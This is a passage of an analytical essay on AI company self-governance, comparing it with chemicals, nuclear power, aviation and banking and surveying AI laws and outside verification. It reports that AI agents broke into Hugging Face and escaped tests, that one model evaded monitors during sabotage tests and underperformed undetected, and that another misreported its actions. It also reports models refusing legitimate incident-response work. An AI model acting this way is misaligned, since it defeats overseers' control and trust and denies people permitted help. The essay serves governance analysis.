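| GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said on 28 September it would not release | A "bar" for the model's behaviour | A launch expected in October |

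OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume once it had made that work safer. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the models it intended to release. The experts who spoke to Nolan said the models in the attack had reached the Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI's own framework required at least these pauses; otherwise, OpenAI did more than its thresholds required.

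A published rule clearly applied to Astra, since a Critical rating calls for a halt to development. But when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it suspected Astra was Critical, it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing met those requirements, while a significant amount of other work was still on hold.

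This probably complied with the rule as written. The rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, not until it had finished installing them, and at that stage the company only suspected that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI had never published what a Critical model would need, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out sixteen months earlier. The company therefore wrote the standard when it already had a model to apply it to, and then judged for itself that the model met it.

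OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its suspicion, because it believed its safeguards had by then reduced the risk enough. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on that attack, to see whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

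OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. It could also deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI added monitoring of customers' use as a further layer of protection, even though Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. It argued that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol when not told to break them. OpenAI showed some caution by not launching in early August, but a more cautious company might have waited until its monitors worked better.

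GPT-6.1 Astra is the more telling case because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas this model fell short in how it behaved. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the limits of its task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), and it seems to have set this bar itself. A company that wanted to launch could have called the results a small step backwards in an otherwise better model, and few outsiders could have disputed that.

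In early October, Newsradio 600 KOGO reported that OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until it had further safeguards. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, so this was either a new pause or a late report of the earlier one.

### Who decided, who paid and who was watching

OpenAI generally uses "we" in its statements about these delays. A spokesperson said that the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, oversaw the review of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI has not made clear whether the committee insisted on any of the delays or simply agreed with management. If it insisted, OpenAI's unusual structure worked as its designers hoped. If it only agreed, the delays show that management was careful this time, but outsiders can learn little from them about what different managers would do.

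OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum of money. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also gave up some early business. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to organisations that defend themselves against hackers as a critical source of revenue, but at first gave only a small group, including the US government, access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

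Caution can also cause problems for customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Hugging Face had already run into this problem when it tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack in July. The models refused to help, so it turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

It is hard to tell how far OpenAI delayed Astra by choice and how far it was responding to the government. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That suggests that nobody ordered the delay. But the administration had briefed companies that same week on a new process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI had reason to appear responsible. Members of Congress had also introduced the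 AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the attack. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. President Trump, however, resisted calls to slow AI development, so not all the political pressure was for delay.

OpenAI was under pressure from its own staff too. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, says that the company was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. His account supports the claim that competition for staff can make a company more careful, but it also makes the summer's decisions weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave when neither Congress nor its employees were paying attention. Even the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came during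 a broader push within the industry to slow down, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

### Anthropic's different answer

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic released a safer, restricted version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. In the remarks Axios published, she presented this as the company's choice and didn't mention any rule requiring it or the sales it would lose.

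In August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause. It said the safeguards described in a 186-page report were enough, provided it followed them. Axios saw this as a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public.

Anthropic's position may have been at least as careful as OpenAI's, since a company with better safeguards should need fewer emergency pauses. OpenAI may have paused because it took the danger seriously, because its earlier precautions were poor, or both. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign but argued that what mattered was whether companies gave themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards. To apply that test, outsiders would need to know how safe each company's models were when it resumed work, and they could learn little from the length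 of the pause. Anthropic did pause general releases of new advanced models in November, so its view of either its safeguards or the danger had changed.

### Decisions that nobody announced

Outsiders know about these cases mainly because the companies published something. OpenAI drew attention to the ambiguous sentence in its own framework, and Midas could compare Google's answers with its model cards only because Google had provided both. A company that published vaguer rules and fewer test scores would give its critics less to find. OpenAI appears in this record more often than its rivals, for both disputed launches and delays, partly because it discloses more about both. Counting known violations would therefore be a poor way to rank companies by how well they keep their commitments.

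Delays are just as hard to count. A company does not have to announce that it postponed a model the public had never heard of, so some careful decisions get no credit. It may also call a delay a safety measure when the model was late or disappointing for other reasons. Outsiders would need the test results and the original timetable to tell the difference.

The least visible decisions concern models that a company uses only internally. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased system more capable than Sol. OpenAI has since deactivated the model but had not publicly named it by September. The public learned of it only because it broke into another company. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had evidently not given the unnamed model that rating. It is not publicly known whether anyone at the company had argued that it should.

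Outsiders usually don't learn about disagreements inside a company. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asked for another month of tests before a launch this year and the company's leaders allowed two days, the leaders would have acted within the framework. Nobody outside would know unless someone at the company talked about it.

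## How has self-governance worked in other dangerous industries?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant owners, aircraft makers and banks have judged parts of their own safety, and researchers have studied their record for much longer than they have studied AI companies. The results range from an apparent success in nuclear power to two crashes of Boeing planes that killed 346 people. Boeing and the banks had less freedom than an AI company has under its own safety framework, because public authorities wrote their rules, but the companies still supplied much of the evidence that they were following those rules.

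| Scheme | Who wrote the rules | Who applied them | Who could check | What happened to violators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: Responsible Care, from 1989 | A trade association | Each company, which set its own targets | At first, nobody outside the company had to | Offers of help, and no expulsions in the first decade | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies |
| Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | An institute that the plant owners fund | Each plant | The institute's inspectors and a government regulator | Trouble getting insurance, and possibly a government shutdown | No comparable American accident since |
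| Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX, in service from 2017 | The government | Boeing, some of whose employees checked its work for the government | A government regulator | Little until the second crash, then a worldwide grounding | Two crashes |
| Banking: banks' own risk models, from 2007 | Regulators, though banks built the models | Each bank | Supervisors, who approved the models | No specified penalty for a poor model | Banks understated their risks |

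### Chemicals: a code without penalties

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered when others had accidents. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association made all its members adopt a code called Responsible Care. According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public distrusts.

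The code contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. It called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, and left each company to decide how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association offered help to slow members but had never expelled one for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

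King and Lenox tested the code with data that American factories have to file on their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, before Responsible Care existed, to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from a factory of its size in the same branch of the industry.

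Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than this benchmark when the programme began, and they did not improve faster than non-members afterwards. In some tests they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study therefore does not establish that membership made any company worse, but it gives good reason to doubt that membership made companies cleaner. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Emissions fell faster after 1990, but companies outside the programme accounted for the acceleration.

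King and Lenox think a code like this can act as a "smoke screen". When every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst companies and press them to change. An association can also improve the public's opinion of its members without reducing their pollution.

The study has limits. Members may have looked dirtier than other companies at the start because they reported their emissions more scrupulously. King and Lenox also measured routine pollution, but parts of the code dealt with emergencies, and major accidents were too rare to compare.

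The industry later toughened the programme. It responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, praised the programme's compulsory compliance and auditing. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a government report said his work with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. These changes addressed the programme's main weakness but took more than a decade, even though *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian research council, had identified that weakness in 1994.

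### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in American nuclear power history. Utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants afterwards, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). Owners who had done nothing wrong lost billions of dollars because one plant failed. Rees named his history of the industry *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament.

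The industry's leaders set up INPO within six months, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had appointed. The institute evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses problems and helps plants fix them. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says its oversight "goes well beyond" that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator.

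INPO can also call on more powerful organisations. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurance adds to the pressure. Devanney, who writes a newsletter, says that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and that federal law in effect makes plant owners insure one another. If so, each owner has a financial reason to want strict inspections of the others.

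This arrangement does not give owners the same interests as the public. Utilities cannot see the risks of their plants as the public does, because their financial exposure is limited, according to a passage published by the National Academies. Any harm beyond that limit is an external cost, which is partly why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exists.

Rees regards INPO as highly successful. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of nuclear power and finance, also partly credit it for the nuclear industry's better management of risk, citing its thorough monitoring and strong incentives. But the evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members and cannot easily separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. A long period without an accident also proves less than it seems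 to. Wallace notes that American reactors had run for a combined 400 years without a major event before Three Mile Island, so a month before the accident, a plant owner could have cited that record as proof that the existing precautions worked.

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. Ellis, a former head of the institute, asks in the subtitle of a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, why the system works and why others cannot replicate it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that the commission's co-chairman wanted one only in addition to strong federal regulation.

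INPO itself is under strain too. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the E&E News article, several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. King and Lenox list a small number of companies and weak economic competition among the conditions that helped INPO, and many new companies would weaken both conditions.

### Aviation: checkers on the company's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf whether designs meet its rules.

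The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Some of the authorized representatives knew about parts of the problem for years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found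 no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which played a part in the crashes. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

In a survey Boeing carried out that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 737 MAX was competing with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

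The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure the representatives were independent enough. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is more troubling than a breach would be, because it means the process allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft without fully understanding the software involved in both crashes.

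The FAA did not always use the power it had. The committee describes cases where the agency's managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. The auditor notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, so delegation does not have to end this way. The sounder criticism is that the FAA relied on Boeing's employees without protecting them from Boeing.

### Banking: a reward for optimism

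Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Riskier loans require more capital. International rules introduced in 2007 let banks estimate the risks with their own models, once supervisors had approved the models. A bank that reported a lower chance of default could hold less capital against the same loan.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, only 45 of which adopted the approach of using their own risk estimates to set their capital requirements. Supervisors approved these banks' models one group of loans at a time, which created a natural experiment. A firm might have borrowed from two banks, one whose estimate already determined its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not yet count. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within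 a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that counted towards capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

In every year from 2008 to 2012, the banks also underestimated how many of these loans would default. If they had used the actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76%.

Lack of skill does not explain the gap, because the models that counted predicted defaults better than the others did. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Firms tend to borrow from whichever bank rates them least risky, so a bank can attract borrowers whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the gap, but they think the interest rates point to something more deliberate.

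Supervisors had examined all of these models, but they had hundreds to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. The understatement was concentrated in new loans, where it was harder to detect. The banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors might have noticed.

American data show a similar pattern. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared different banks' risk estimates for the same large loans, which the banks had made jointly. One of the 15 banks reported default risks that were on average 25% below the group's median, and another was 69% above it. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low figure, tended to report less risk. This tendency was stronger for loans to privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less.

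Regulators have also found that a better rule does not necessarily produce better reporting. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that after a rule change meant to capture more of the risk in American banks' trading, the banks reported 35% less risk and underreporting rose by 50%.

### What separated the better results from the worse?

Four cases are too few to prove that any one condition was decisive, and these four are famous partly because of how they turned out. But some explanations fit them much better than others.

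A shared reputation was not enough to make every company do its part. Chemical companies and nuclear plant owners each learned from a disaster that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident, and each group set up an industry-wide scheme in response. The nuclear scheme also had inspectors who visited every plant, and it was backed by a regulator that could close one. The chemical scheme had neither, so a company could enjoy the benefits of membership while leaving the expensive work to others.

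A powerful regulator was not enough either. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and bank supervisors could have rejected a bank's risk model. But both relied heavily on information from companies that stood to gain from approval, and neither saw the whole problem in time. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, visited nuclear plants to check conditions themselves.

Competition gave banks a stronger incentive to understate their risks. Behn and colleagues found that banks using their own risk models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, so those that understated their risks also gained customers. Nuclear utilities faced less competition, so they had less to lose by spending an extra month on repairs.

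In aviation and banking, people inside the companies knew more than the regulators did, as supporters of self-governance would expect. A Boeing employee identified weaknesses that later contributed to both crashes, and the banks' interest rates reflected risks that their official estimates left out. In both industries, this knowledge did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

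The findings on chemicals and banking depend on things researchers can count. Factories report their emissions in pounds, and loan records show whether a borrower defaulted within a year. If an AI company estimates that a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, there is no record of similar events to check that estimate against. AI companies therefore have even more room than the banks had to make optimistic estimates. A few years without a catastrophe would not prove that the risk was low, as the nuclear industry's record before 1979 shows.

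Plosser and Santos's method, however, does not need a disaster, because it detects bias by comparing several estimates of the same risk. Several evaluators could likewise assess the same AI model without seeing one another's conclusions. If the company regularly gave the lowest estimate of risk, that would be a warning sign but not proof that it was wrong, because all the evaluators might be using the same flawed tests.

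AI also lacks the settled standards that inspectors apply at nuclear plants, which limits how far David Robinson's call for nuclear-style care at AI companies could be put into practice. For now, inspectors could judge an AI company's procedures more confidently than its results. They could check, for example, whether it ran the tests it had promised and followed up its security alerts. Responsible Care shows that companies can adopt good procedures on paper without doing any better. But outside inspection of those procedures is still better than a company's own assessment, and an inspector might have asked OpenAI before July 2026 about its agents' unauthorised internet use.

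Even mature standards can fail when a company adds something new to an old product. The Department of Transportation's auditor found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. AI companies have a similar reason to call an update immaterial if material updates require a full set of tests.

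The largest difference is that AI companies are not as dependent on one another's safety as nuclear plant owners are. When one developer has to withdraw a model, its rivals can win its customers. A deadly accident at one company would probably bring stricter laws for all of them, but AI companies do not insure one another, and a developer that let a rival's engineers into its laboratories would risk losing its trade secrets. Inspectors who work for none of the competitors would avoid that problem.

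Some of the lessons apply even without shared fate or exact measurement. Membership in a scheme, for example, is poor evidence of safety unless somebody checks the members. Signing the Seoul commitments or joining the Frontier Model Forum shows that a company has accepted certain goals, as joining Responsible Care did for chemical companies. If customers treat either as a safety certificate, they may stop asking which members are careless.

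An AI company that relies on its safety staff to uncover bad news gives them a harder job than Boeing's representatives had. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to act for the government, and well over a third of those surveyed still perceived undue pressure. Safety staff at an AI company usually have no such duty, and their employer may discipline them for telling an outside evaluator too much.

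Nuclear plant owners accepted intrusive inspections only after an accident showed them how much another owner's mistake could hurt them. AI companies deserve some credit for writing safety frameworks before a disaster on that scale. But they have not yet seen an accident like the one that persuaded plant owners to let outsiders in, so an industry-run inspectorate would have to recruit them without one.

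## Would legal duties and outside checks lead to better decisions?

Governments can impose outside scrutiny on AI companies before an accident happens. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted laws on advanced AI since 2024. But these laws mostly require companies to follow safety rules they write themselves.

### Binding companies to their own rules

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most strictly to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the risks of using models internally, and the use of outside assessors. The law sets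 no thresholds of its own, and a company could apparently comply by describing an approach that seldom uses outside assessors.

A company must also publish a justification for any material change to its framework, which xAI did not do in 2025. But the company has 30 days to publish the new version and the justification, so it could relax a rule and launch a model weeks before explaining the change.

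New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording as California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further regulations. That office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

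The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

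In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would replace the main duties in the state laws with federal ones.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who writes the detailed rules | The company | The company, though a state office can add regulations | The company, within the Act and, if it signed, the code | The company, above a federal minimum |
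| Who checks | The attorney general | A state office and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office | Auditors, and licensed verifiers at the largest companies |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
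| Power over a model | None | None in its transparency and reporting rules | The Commission can order measures to reduce risk | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model for a limited time |

Both states weakened their laws before finalizing them. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. New York cut its fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

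The remaining fines are tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year early in 2026. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every half hour, whereas 3% of its annual revenue would have been almost $600 million.

### The disputed launches under these laws

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. The law excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a sincere belief that it had complied might not protect OpenAI. A court would have to decide what the disputed sentence in the framework required.

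But only the attorney general can bring that case, and nobody has the power to delay a launch while it is being argued. Even if OpenAI had been certain to lose, it could have launched on the same day and paid the fine later. The law might have affected the decision mainly through the risk of embarrassment, or because the company's lawyers asked to see the wording before the launch.

Google released its updated Deep Think a week later. SB 53 required it to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time of release if the update was a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each company's own framework explains how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the law relies on Google's judgement. SB 53 is more useful for finding out which model Deep Think was running on, because it forbids materially false statements about compliance. That gives the attorney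 general a reason to examine what Google told the Midas Project.

xAI's coding model, which exceeded the company's own limit on lying, came out before SB 53 took effect. The same launch today would seem easy to punish, because the limit was a number. Even so, xAI might escape. The duty covers only frontier models, and a fast coding model may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

The RAISE Act would have changed little in these cases unless New York's new office had already written regulations defining a substantial change. With its current powers, the European Commission could have done more in February. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its staff could have tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI believed it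 lacked. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this, and the Commission might not have had one either.

### Do such laws reward vague promises?

When breaking a promise is illegal, a company has a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to run a particular test before every launch and a competitor promises to test "as appropriate". If both skip the test, only the company that named it has clearly broken the law.

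Gallagher thinks Anthropic has already responded in this way, by placing a thinner compliance document under SB 53 and leaving its more detailed policy voluntary. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that the law's open wording may be a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support, because the company dropped its fixed figures for testing effort after a year, and a legislature could not have corrected them as quickly. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in the American laws may also become outdated as developers learn to train more capable models with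 less computing power.

Ball's argument counts against writing technical standards into a statute, but it does not show that the regulated companies should write them. Gallagher agrees with him about legislators and suggests accounting as a model for an alternative. A specialist nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American companies' accounts, and a federal regulator oversees it.

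The FRONTIER Act offers a simpler compromise, in which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A company could still use phrases like "as appropriate" where the requirements allowed them, but it could no longer gain an advantage by leaving out a subject its competitors covered in detail.

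### Enforcement so far

The public can see little of how California enforces SB 53. The attorney general will not say whether he is investigating OpenAI. The state does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and that summary will leave out names.

Before 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office could engage with companies only informally, but it can now compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue". On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web has reported that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's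 reach. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the most serious incidents of the year.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached a full House vote.

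The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close a gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. Under SB 53, companies must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. The bill would make them report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under the bill, but the May warnings might still have gone unreported because the staff who saw them did not understand their significance.

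The bill is weaker on false statements than SB 53, the law it would replace. SB 53 covers any materially false statement about a company's compliance, but the bill covers only statements in the report that accompanies a new model, and only if the company knew they were inaccurate.

### What outsiders see, who pays them and what they can stop

Proposals for independent verification range from invited guests to supervisors with the power to halt a launch.

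| Design | What the outsiders see | Who pays them | Can they stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under contract | What the company agrees to show them | Depends on the contract | No |
| Permanent access, promised in September 2026 | About as much as an employee | No independent funding announced | No |
| Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act | All the records, systems and staff they reasonably need | The company, which may not tie the fee to the result | No |
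| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | The same, on a continuing basis | The company retains a verifier of its choice | No, but they must refer an imminent danger to the government |
| A supervisor with stop authority | As much as an employee, including full records of decisions | A fund to which all the companies contribute | Yes, for a short list of actions |

Evaluators under contract depend on the company's invitation, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised permanent access, and Anthropic has begun to provide it. With that access, an evaluator could trace a problem back to the first warning without asking for a new contract.

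Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic offered bank supervision as its model but left out three things that make it work. First, a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. Second, the supervisor can move step by step from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor has the power to act if those steps fail, for example by freezing a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything it did.

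An auditor also needs a standard to compare the company with. AVERI, an institute that Gallagher describes as starting to build the infrastructure for verification, could help outsiders establish whether a company followed its own rules. But Gallagher objects that a company with empty rules would pass. The FRONTIER Act therefore calls for two kinds of check. A yearly audit would examine whether each large developer had followed its framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

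The licensed verifiers resemble a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what results it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Supporters say this avoids writing methods into law that will soon be out of date. Fathom, which campaigns for the FRONTIER Act, says the bill does not "freeze a single testing method into statute". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* adds that the government could draw on outside specialists and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Freedman and Hadfield expect the system to move expertise out of the AI companies over time and to give insurers evidence for setting prices.

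A company would choose its own verifier and could look for a lenient one, just as firms tend to borrow from whichever bank rates them least risky. To discourage leniency, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of the required safety, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a strong reason to be frank, but the penalty works only when someone discovers the failure. A lenient verifier of safeguards against a pandemic could keep its licence and customers for many years because no attacker had yet tried to defeat them.

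Verifiers would also apply a loose standard. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model expected to bring society $300 billion in benefits and $1 billion in harm would pass, even if a month's delay costing $300 million would halve the harm and save $500 million. A better test would be whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who can block training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

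They also propose that companies keep a record of every important decision. Before acting, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it, and it would later add what happened. The supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary without the challengers' names. If OpenAI had kept such a record for GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could have learned whether anyone had objected to its reading of the framework. If a company's leaders overruled safety staff who wanted another month of tests, the record would show which leaders did so.

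Another proposal is to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a review defined in advance. A widening gap would suggest that problems found in one model were still unresolved when work began on the next. The supervisor would have to measure both periods itself, since a company could count building time from a late start date or declare the review finished early.

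Any company could publish its decision records and its two figures now without slowing down. Creating a power to stop a launch would require a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think it should take effect only once enough companies have signed, so that no company binds itself alone. They concede that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw, so they expect a law will eventually be necessary. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and might benefit if companies adopted the idea. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recognise that supervisors can fail to use their powers. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023.

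### What tests cannot establish

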